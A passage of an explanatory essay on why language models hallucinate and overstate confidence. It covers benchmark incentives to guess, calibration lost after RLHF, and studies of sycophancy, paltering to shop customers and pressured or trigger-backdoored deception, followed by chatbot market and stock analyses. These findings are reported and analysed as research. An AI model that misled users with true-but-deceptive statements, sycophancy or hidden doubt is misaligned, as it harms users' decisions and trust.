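Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. No date's probability is above it, so δ is zero and the sorter rejects every date, which is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the real one. Since half the test items are the real date, the sorting error rate is 1/2. If we ignore "I don't know" as a possible answer, the model must be wrong at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

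A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be poor at predicting text that states people's birthdays. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave a group of answers too much probability in total, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to make that correction. A well-calibrated base model therefore has to make errors about facts it has no way of knowing.

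The same formula explains why these errors are plausible. Spelling, grammar and date formats follow patterns, so valid examples are easy to tell from invalid ones, and base models rarely make mistakes in them. But a date's format doesn't reveal which date is correct. Similarly, a base model can learn the form of a market forecast much more reliably than any particular figure.

### Facts that appear only once

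For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues deduce that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get about 20% or more of birthday questions wrong.

The rule rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised for unseen events. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts it omits. The facts that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and half a point at a billion.

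Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rule in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. When they made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of its training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases. This fits the theory, in which a base model can avoid such errors only by giving up calibration.

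The theory covers an idealised case in which the training text is free of errors, no fact helps to predict another, and users ask about the same mix of facts as the text contains. It also doesn't explain some hallucinations, such as the invented references for which models became notorious. Authors repeat the titles of their publications on web pages and CVs, so few titles should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

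The compostable-net question differs slightly because no training text contains the true figure for 2030. Under the theory, an admission of ignorance is a valid answer, but a base model will produce one only about as often as one appears in similar texts. Market reports are written to give figures, so a base model would probably write something like answer B even without encouragement from raters.

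### Why a test can reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to teach this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing earns about 20 points and produces about 80 false statements, while abstaining earns no points.

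Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score each answer to a real user's question out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, but if each error subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from declining questions.

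This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped models. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, but measuring the effect would require changing the tests that guide a model's development and seeing whether the model guesses less. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can encourage guessing more directly, because it often applies the same one-or-zero marking during training. To affect answers to questions without an answer key, such as the fishing-net one, a habit of guessing would have to carry over from questions that have one.

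### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much an error costs. The question includes a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only when p is above t.

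| Threshold stated | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 20% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

For the Nature version, the researchers tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This cut errors but lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the method improved every model's score.

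The penalty mattered more for this result than telling the models about it, because the method also raised all four scores when the researchers applied the penalty without stating it. Stating the penalty also helped models without the consistency check. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

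Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a form of error penalty, a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues say this is arguably better than plain accuracy, but note that a 50% threshold doesn't suit every situation and suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

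They also acknowledge objections to their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to follow one in tests and still guess in conversation. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no place for hedges such as "I would guess". A market analysis might contain thirty claims of varying certainty, and a reader could learn little about them from a single mark for the whole answer.

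Evidence also suggests that many models don't follow the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The explicit option to abstain affected the models' decisions far more than the threshold did. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, their decisions barely depended on the threshold.

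Larger models respond more to a stated threshold. The four leading models in the Nature study abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But wording still matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to a stated threshold until the instruction was paraphrased. A high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model abstains based on an estimate of its chances of being right.

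### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known evidence against post-training comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint this result but also cite OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The two findings are compatible because a model can make fewer false statements and still be overconfident in the ones that remain.

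Reinforcement learning can damage calibration even if the reward is accurate and no rater favours a confident tone. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these are the true odds. Training on text prediction keeps the probabilities there because any other split predicts worse. Under a reward for correct answers, a model that answers in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while one that always gives A is right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes A towards 100%, and the model becomes certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

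In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations to test a similar prediction. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many chat models were overconfident.

The loss of calibration varies greatly between models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their chat versions on a hard multiple-choice test. Calibration error was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for the chat versions, while accuracy changed by about three percentage points at most. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reported a rise from 0.06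 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Users don't see these probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence. The chat versions were again worse calibrated on average. Their stated confidence was also 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average for an answer that appeared as their own than for the same answer from a user, depending on how the researchers asked.

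### Which stage of training adds the confidence

These comparisons treat post-training as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of preference-based training from those of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Open models allow a finer comparison because their developers publish a version from each stage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and the one trained with direct preference optimisation was clearly the worst calibrated. Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (average confidence minus accuracy) was, on average across four model families, 9.3 percentage points higher after the preference stage than after supervised fine-tuning.

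Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions at every stage of training. They counted the wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The last column below shows the share of all answers at that level of confidence that were wrong.

| Stage | Wrong answers at 95% or more | All answers at 95% or more | Share wrong |
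|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 1,508 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 3,208 | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 621 | 5,362 | 12% |
| Checkable problems | 852 | 6,334 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but confident correct answers also increased, so the share of confident answers that were wrong only about tripled. The preference stage added 363 of the 789 extra errors, more than any other stage but less than half. These figures need confirmation, because elsewhere in the paper some tables show accuracy rising after instruction tuning and others show it falling.

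The training method may matter more than the raters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one chat model in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its calibration error to 0.034, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, only slightly below where it started. Direct preference optimisation gave results similar to reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF usually lowered calibration error in the experiments by Leng and colleagues, so preference-based training doesn't always do harm.

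The case against preference-based training is stronger for sycophantic agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of such agreement more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through later training. Raters' tastes may not be responsible even for this increase. In many of the training pairs, a large model's answer counted as better than a much smaller model's without a judge comparing the two. Training only on these pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

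Preference-based training therefore seems to amplify confidence and agreement more than it serves as the main source of false content. Some weaknesses in handling evidence exist before it begins. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well successive versions of OLMo 3 discounted sources with incoherent methods or fabricated statistics. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was already sensitive to incoherent methods (0.44) but almost insensitive to fabricated statistics (0.02). The second score was still 0.02 after the preference stage and rose only to 0.06 after further reinforcement learning.

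## When a plausible answer is also a dishonest one

A model that barely discounts fabricated statistics can repeat one honestly if it internally represents the figure as true. Two models could therefore give the same $412 million figure for compostable fishing nets with only one of them being dishonest.

| Case | What the model represents as true | What it answers | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
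| Honest mistake | The market will be worth $412 million, a figure learned from a bad report | "$412 million" | Yes |
| Knowing falsehood | No reliable estimate exists, and this number is made up | "$412 million" | No |
| Unsettled assertion | Many figures are possible and none stands out | "$412 million", with no hedge | Not about its confidence |
| Paltering | Published estimates conflict, and one ends at $80 million | "One published range starts at $200 million" | In each sentence, but not in the impression it gives |

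An answer can lack evidence without being dishonest. If the model changed the unsettled assertion to "my guess is around $400 million", the answer would be honest but still unsupported. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, and citations can support every one of those statements. A definition of honesty that covers only explicit claims would excuse it. It seems better to also judge what an ordinary reader will conclude from the answer, because otherwise a model could freely mislead people by leaving out half of the evidence.

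The rater sees the same words in the first three cases, so the reward is the same. Deceptive inflation can occur in all four cases. It happens when raters overrate a policy because they can't see everything it did.

### Frankfurt on lies and bullshit

The unsettled assertion resembles what philosophers call bullshit in people. In *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, Frankfurt asked how it differs from lying. One of his examples comes from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After having her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal wasn't lying, because she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was bothered that she hadn't even tried to get the description right. Frankfurt considered this "indifference to how things really are" the essence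 of bullshit.

Unlike a liar, a bullshitter needs no view about the truth, and what he says may happen to be true. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he tries to deceive us about "his enterprise" by seeming to report facts when he is trying to make an impression. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because liars at least acknowledge that the truth matters.

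In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They distinguished this from "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They reasoned that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to convey truths, and that any intentions it does have come from a design that aims at convincing, human-like text, with accuracy as a by-product.

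Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, broadly agreed with the comparison but found two gaps in the argument. First, indifference may itself be an attitude, which a mindless machine can't have. Second, even if lacking an attitude is enough, a bullshitter must be a speaker, and on the usual view speaking requires intentions. For example, wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

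Fisher therefore proposed a definition that doesn't mention minds. A model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a claim that it has not first assessed for truth. On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, including laughing onlookers. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. It looked to Fisher as if ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, though she left the cause open.

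*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) rejects the Frankfurtian critique more completely, arguing that its broader aims are incoherent and that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education.

The argument from design is also weaker than it looks, because a model trained to sound convincing still learns something about what is true. Testing whether that knowledge influences the model's claims takes experiments rather than a single answer, since a speaker who is indifferent to the truth is sometimes right by luck.

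### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure that compares beliefs and claims over many statements. For each statement, p is the probability the model assigns to its being true, and y is 1 if the model's answer claims it is true and 0 if the answer claims it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|, where r(p, y) = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q)).

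Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The quantity r is the usual correlation coefficient, applied where one variable has only two values. Claims closely follow beliefs when the index is near 0 and are almost unrelated to them when it is near 1.

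Suppose a language model working as a shop assistant gives four vacuum cleaners probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a fine-dust filter. It then tells customers which ones have the filter.

| Claims about the four vacuum cleaners | Correlation r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |

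The consistent liar in the second row gets the same low index as the honest assistant because it has to keep track of its beliefs to reverse them. Liang and colleagues intended this, and the sign of r tells the two apart. The assistant in the last row says yes unless it is almost sure that the answer is no. Its beliefs fully determine its claims, but its index is still 0.35. This is a weakness of the index, since a higher value can reflect a lower standard for saying yes as well as indifference to the truth.

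The researchers' main experiment used a simulated shop with 1,200 base scenarios. The customer asked for a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant model also had a table of features, some of them unspecified. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, with the requested feature present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product, giving 3,600 in total. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The trained versions came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

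To measure claims, they had another language model classify what the assistant said about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. To measure belief, they asked the assistant directly whether the product had the feature, told it to answer only "1" for yes or "2" for no, and recorded the probability of the first token.

| Feature of the cheapest product | Llama 3 8B claims it is present, before → after RLHF | Llama 2 7B, before → after RLHF |
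|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The table is stronger evidence than the index because it doesn't depend on any measure of belief. When the feature was absent, the prompt contained the correct answer, and Llama 3 8B gave the customer that answer 61.9% of the time before training and only 25.8% afterwards.

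This was a severe test because it put small models in a sales role and trained them with rewards for immediate satisfaction. Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: paltering, unverified claims, weasel words and empty rhetoric. In the sales role, training raised paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, each of the four rose by only about 8–10%.

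### True statements that mislead

In one shop conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three products had one. Before RLHF, the model correctly recommended the cheaper of the two, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 product as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". This was literally true because the product table didn't specify that product's filter type, but the model didn't tell the customer so, or mention that the $302 product definitely had the filter. It also said the $268 product was popular with customers, which nothing in the table supported.

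Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much such language worsened the outcome of the customer's decision. Each coefficient gives the expected change in that outcome when one kind of misleading language is present and the other three are held fixed.

| Kind of language | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
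| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Paltering became more common and more harmful. A likely reason is that the trained model used it to steer customers towards products that lacked what they wanted, though the regression doesn't test this.

The labels are less certain than the customers' losses. The judge model had to identify statements that "intentionally" omit context, but it couldn't observe intentions. When ten people judged each of 30 answers for paltering, their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the majority's judgment 70% of the time. Its instructions also listed "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so it may have counted honest hedges as bullshit.

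### Belief or token probability

The index measures a model's belief by the probability of a token. The model could answer only yes or no, even when the feature was unspecified. A model without a view still had to divide its probability between the two, so a value of 0.5 could mean that it had no information or that it judged the chances even. The same trained network also produces both this answer and the sales talk, so a general habit of saying yes could affect both. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

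They nevertheless found that the model's claims had changed much more than these measured beliefs, and concluded that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. This reading is reasonable for features that the table listed as absent, but less secure for unspecified ones, where it isn't clear what the model should have believed.

The index seems least informative in a further test of two OpenAI models, because the researchers used only true statements about products' defects, all of which the models had in their prompts. If a model believes every statement about equally, its beliefs can't correlate with its answers, whatever they are. The high scores, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, therefore seem to be weak evidence of almost complete indifference. The printed correlations also don't match the index values, apparently because of a misplaced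 decimal point.

When it works well, the index shows whether a model's sales talk agrees with its answer to a direct question. Disagreement is good evidence of inconsistency, but to call it dishonesty we need other evidence that the direct answer is closer to what the model represents.

### Doubts that the answer leaves out

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate each answer from 0 to 1 on "belief", how likely it was to be correct, and "commitment", how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Some test scenarios pressured models to mislead without telling them to. A separate model read the reasoning and the answer, and flagged attempts to mislead.

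In these scenarios, with no special instructions, flagged answers from Qwen3 32B and GLM 4.7 Flash had belief ratings 0.22 to 0.49 lower than their other answers, but commitment was only 0.02 to 0.18 lower. The low belief largely persisted when the models rated the same answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. Belief then averaged 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. So the models could often express doubt about a misleading answer when asked, but someone reading only the answer wouldn't see that doubt. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, student annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

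The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of choosing an unethical option. They call this preference fine-tuning, but it was supervised training without comparisons by raters. Commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 on both sets of pressure scenarios, while belief barely changed. On one set, when shown a deceptive and an honest answer, the model predicted 74% of the time that it would give the deceptive one, up from 31%. It still recognised at least 95% of deceptive answers when asked about them afterwards.

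If a model recognises afterwards that its answer was false, that doesn't prove it knew better while writing. Asad and colleagues could detect deception from the model's internal activity, but found no evidence that this signal was active as the model produced the answer. The belief ratings are also self-reports, and they can fail completely. Two of the models trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the message contained a trigger, such as a woman's name, gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87.

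A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones from a model's internal activity, so it doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes on models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They tested falsehoods that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

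| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the probe's score for the falsehoods tested | Falsehoods defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character example answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer "character training", including direct preference optimisation | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 (historical atrocities) | 56% (all topics tested) |

After training on example answers, the model identified itself as the historical figure 98% of the time, but its internal signal hardly changed. Character training changed both its behaviour and the signal, which shows that a method with a preference stage can affect more than wording. The result doesn't show what training on raters' approval would do, because the preference pairs set in-character answers against the model's own out-of-character ones.

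Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe might track how likely a statement is to appear in text instead of whether the model believes it. This ambiguity is a problem here because a statement that often appears in text is also likely to sound plausible. A probe that tracked plausibility instead of truth would miss the errors that matter most, which are false statements that sound right.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training didn't change where the models stored facts, and the internal direction that separates true from false statements stayed very similar. This fits the idea that knowledge survives post-training, but a model can contain such a direction without it affecting the model's answers.

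### The "polite liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) draws a more sweeping conclusion, that RLHF makes models structurally indifferent to truth without giving them any intention to deceive. It argues that because raters prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance, the reward measures how reliable an answer seems, and "truth carries no gradient". The paper offers no new experiment, so its conclusion depends on whether these steps hold.

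Its most useful point is that a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still word its answers too confidently. A model could have a 70% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, get 35 right, and still answer every one with "The answer is X". Its internal probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but users would have no way to know that 15 answers were wrong. Stating all 50 answers as settled is dishonest about the model's confidence, and developers who check only the probabilities would miss this.

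Truth has some influence on the reward, because raters penalise the errors they notice and training on checkable problems rewards correct answers directly. The claim that it has none is therefore too strong. DeVilling's argument fits best where nobody can check the answer, as with the 2030 market.

The argument also depends on models having well-calibrated probabilities behind their confident wording, but many chat models' probabilities are overconfident too. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs, yet writes that such a model "knows, in a functional sense, that it doesn't know". The two statements are compatible if functional knowledge means only an internal signal of uncertainty. But a model that has this signal and hides it is misreporting its own state, which is closer to lying than to indifference, while a model without the signal is just guessing. DeVilling never establishes which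 of these RLHF produces.

DeVilling proposes training models towards a ratio of 1 between an answer's expressed confidence and its evidential support. The idea is sensible, but it needs a common scale for hedging and evidence, and DeVilling concedes that measuring evidential support is an unsolved problem. The ratio also gives the same score, 3, to an answer with confidence 0.9 and support 0.3, which sounds almost certain, and to one with confidence 0.3 and support 0.1, which is already full of hedges.

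### Why approval can change answers without changing knowledge

The reward for an answer depends only on its words. Suppose the assistant model in the shop represents internally that the cheapest vacuum cleaner has no HEPA filter, but gets more approval by saying that it has one. Training can raise the reward by changing how the model gets from that internal state to its answer. Erasing the fact brings no extra reward, because nobody scores the internal state. It might even lower the reward on other questions, since the model uses the same ability to read the table when customers would notice a mistake.

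The formula for an ideally trained policy has no term for what the model represents as true, and under it even a weak preference for false answers can make them much more common. Raising the share of false claims from 11.8% to 67.9%, as happened with Llama 3 8B, requires a reward gap of 2.76 × β. If β is 0.2, the gap is 0.55 points, which corresponds to about 63% of raters preferring the false claim.

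This explains how knowledge can survive such training, but it doesn't show that it always does. Training that changes what a model says can also change what it represents, as character training seems to have done. If only the wording has changed, a direct question in a fresh conversation may reveal the doubt, but if the representation has changed too, the model will affirm the falsehood, and exposing it will take outside evidence. With the $412 million figure, the model probably never had a true value, so the most it could honestly reveal is that it was guessing.

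## Market analyses

Readers can easily mistake a guess for a finding in a market report because these reports all look much alike. They give the market's current size, yearly growth rate and projected size, then list what drives growth and what might slow it. A model trained on thousands of them can write one in the same format for any product, including one whose sales nobody has counted.

The figures are also hard to check. Research firms often publish their headline numbers for free and charge for the tables and methods behind them. Other websites repeat these numbers, so a search may turn up ten pages that agree only because they copied the same source.

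People discover mistakes in market analyses late, if at all. Raters judge a forecast for 2030 years before anyone can compare it with actual sales, and even then, someone would have to count sales using the forecaster's definition of the market. A company that stays out of a market because of a pessimistic report never learns whether it would have made money there.

### Taking a short report apart

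Suppose a chat model with web search writes this invented report:

> According to a trade report, the market for compostable fishing nets was worth $211 million in 2024 and is growing at 11.8% a year. It will reach $412 million by 2030. Stricter regulation, rising consumer demand and cheaper materials are driving this growth. High prices remain a challenge, but companies that enter early will be best placed to gain share.

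| Claim | Basis | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| $211 million in 2024 | Sourced | Which products does the figure cover? |
| Growth of 11.8% a year | Sourced | Growth of what, and over which years? |
| $412 million by 2030 | Inferred from the first two claims | Why should the same rate last for six more years? |
| Regulation, demand and cheaper materials drive growth | Conventional | Which regulation, and how many nets did it sell? |
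| High prices remain a challenge | Conventional | How much more do these nets cost than nylon ones? |
| Early entrants will gain share | Inferred, but from nothing in the report | Have early entrants done well so far? |

A reader can spot a conventional claim by swapping in a different product and checking whether the claim still fits. The sentence about regulation, demand and materials would fit a report on bamboo toothbrushes just as well, though it may still be true.

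The growth rate is harder to check. The arithmetic is correct, since 211 × 1.118⁶ is 412, but that adds no evidence because the model got the third number from the other two.

The reader then buys the trade report and finds both sourced numbers in it. The $211 million covers ropes, traps and lines as well as nets, and nets alone account for $55.9 million. The growth rate does refer to nets. It comes from a survey in which manufacturers reported sales of $40.0 million in 2021 and $55.9 million in 2024, and

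(55.9 / 40.0)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.118.

Finally, the growth estimate depends on who answered the survey. Nine manufacturers did so in 2021, and the same nine plus three others in 2024. The original nine sold $46.3 million worth of nets in 2024, so their sales grew by only 5.0% a year. The other three manufacturers' sales count as market growth only if they are new businesses, rather than ones the first survey missed. The true rate probably lies between 5.0% and 11.8%, and if it continued, the market for nets would reach between $75 million and $109 million in 2030.

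The model's figure is about four to five times as large because the model applied the growth rate for nets to the sales of all gear. Both numbers are in the cited trade report and neither looks wrong by itself, so a reader who checked only that the report exists and contains them would have accepted the figure.

### Stock recommendations from four chatbots

Stock recommendations are easier to test than most market analyses, because anyone can compare them with share prices a month later. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) makes this comparison for recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Both authors work at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, which published the study as a working paper that doesn't necessarily reflect its views.

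On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked each chatbot to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the IBEX 35, on how well their shares would do over the next month. They then calculated the return from buying the five shares with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest, and compared it with the index's return.

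The researchers questioned the models in three ways. The simple request let the model choose its own method. The detailed request specified twelve measures, such as a share's price relative to the company's earnings, and the weight of each. In the third version, a person reviewed the answers to the detailed request and had the model correct its mistakes. The table shows average monthly returns above the index and, in the last column, the share of all companies that the models correctly expected to do better or worse than the index.

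| Platform | Simple request | Detailed request | Detailed, with human corrections | Correct direction, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 55.5% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 56.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 58.9% |

Simple requests, probably the kind most private investors type, earned an average of 0.35% a month above the index, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The information ratio, the average monthly excess return divided by its standard deviation, was 0.06. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of months gives a rough test of skill against luck, with 2 as the usual threshold. Ten months at 0.06 give 0.19. Reaching 2 would take about 1,100 months, or more than 90 years, so an investor might not be able to tell from a lifetime of results whether such advice was any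 good.

The ratio for corrected answers was 0.68, which passes the threshold within ten months. I am still cautious about the gain from human correction.

The reviewers sometimes needed longer than the first trading day to make their corrections, though they used only information from before that day. The models got the direction right slightly less often with corrections (57.1%) than without them (57.9%), so the extra return came from the ten shares a month at the extremes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that ten months is a short period.

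Their review of the chatbots' reasoning bears more directly on plausibility. One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of Spain's Amadeus IT Group. Another converted a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price of 22 times earnings. A third gave every bank the same score of 0.85. One model lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty", which looks like a careful hedge but was not based on any method. When the researchers pointed out a mistake, a model might acknowledge it but keep using the wrong figure.

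Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this a "fluency trap" because the explanations stayed coherent when the numbers were wrong. They report no error rates, so the examples don't show how often the mistakes occur. The mistakes became rarer over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026. The study compared products rather than training methods, so it can't show whether raters' preferences contributed.

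### What the company filings added

The researchers also gave the models the documents that companies had filed with the regulator in the previous month, and averaged the resulting score with the original one. They left Gemini out of this test because its free version could not read attachments in April 2025.

For simple requests, the paper's text gives the rise in monthly excess return as 0.25% to 1.02%, but its main table gives the starting point as 0.35%. The individual results confirm the table's figure, since (−0.72 + 0.69 + 0.94 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.35. However, this average includes Gemini, which did not receive the filings. The three platforms that did receive them started from (−0.72 + 0.69 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.16%, so the gain was slightly larger than either reported starting point implies.

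The same calculation changes the results for the other requests. Each starting figure in the table below is the average for the platforms that received the filings.

| Request | Three platforms, without → with filings | ChatGPT and Perplexity only |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2% → 1.0% | −0.1% → 1.8% |
| Detailed | 2.1% → 1.7% | 1.9% → 2.7% |
| Detailed, with human corrections | 3.1% → 2.0% | 3.3% → 2.9% |

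The filings helped only the models that actually read them. DeepSeek often failed to read long filings to the end, and its results got worse. With DeepSeek excluded, the filings helped with simple and detailed requests but not with corrected ones, and they helped most where the models had the least guidance. This fits how the researchers combined the scores, because the score from the filings counted for half, which improves a poor score and dilutes a good one. Annual reports also appear a month or two after the period they describe, so they may be of little use for predicting next month's share price.

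### Consultants and a misleading business case

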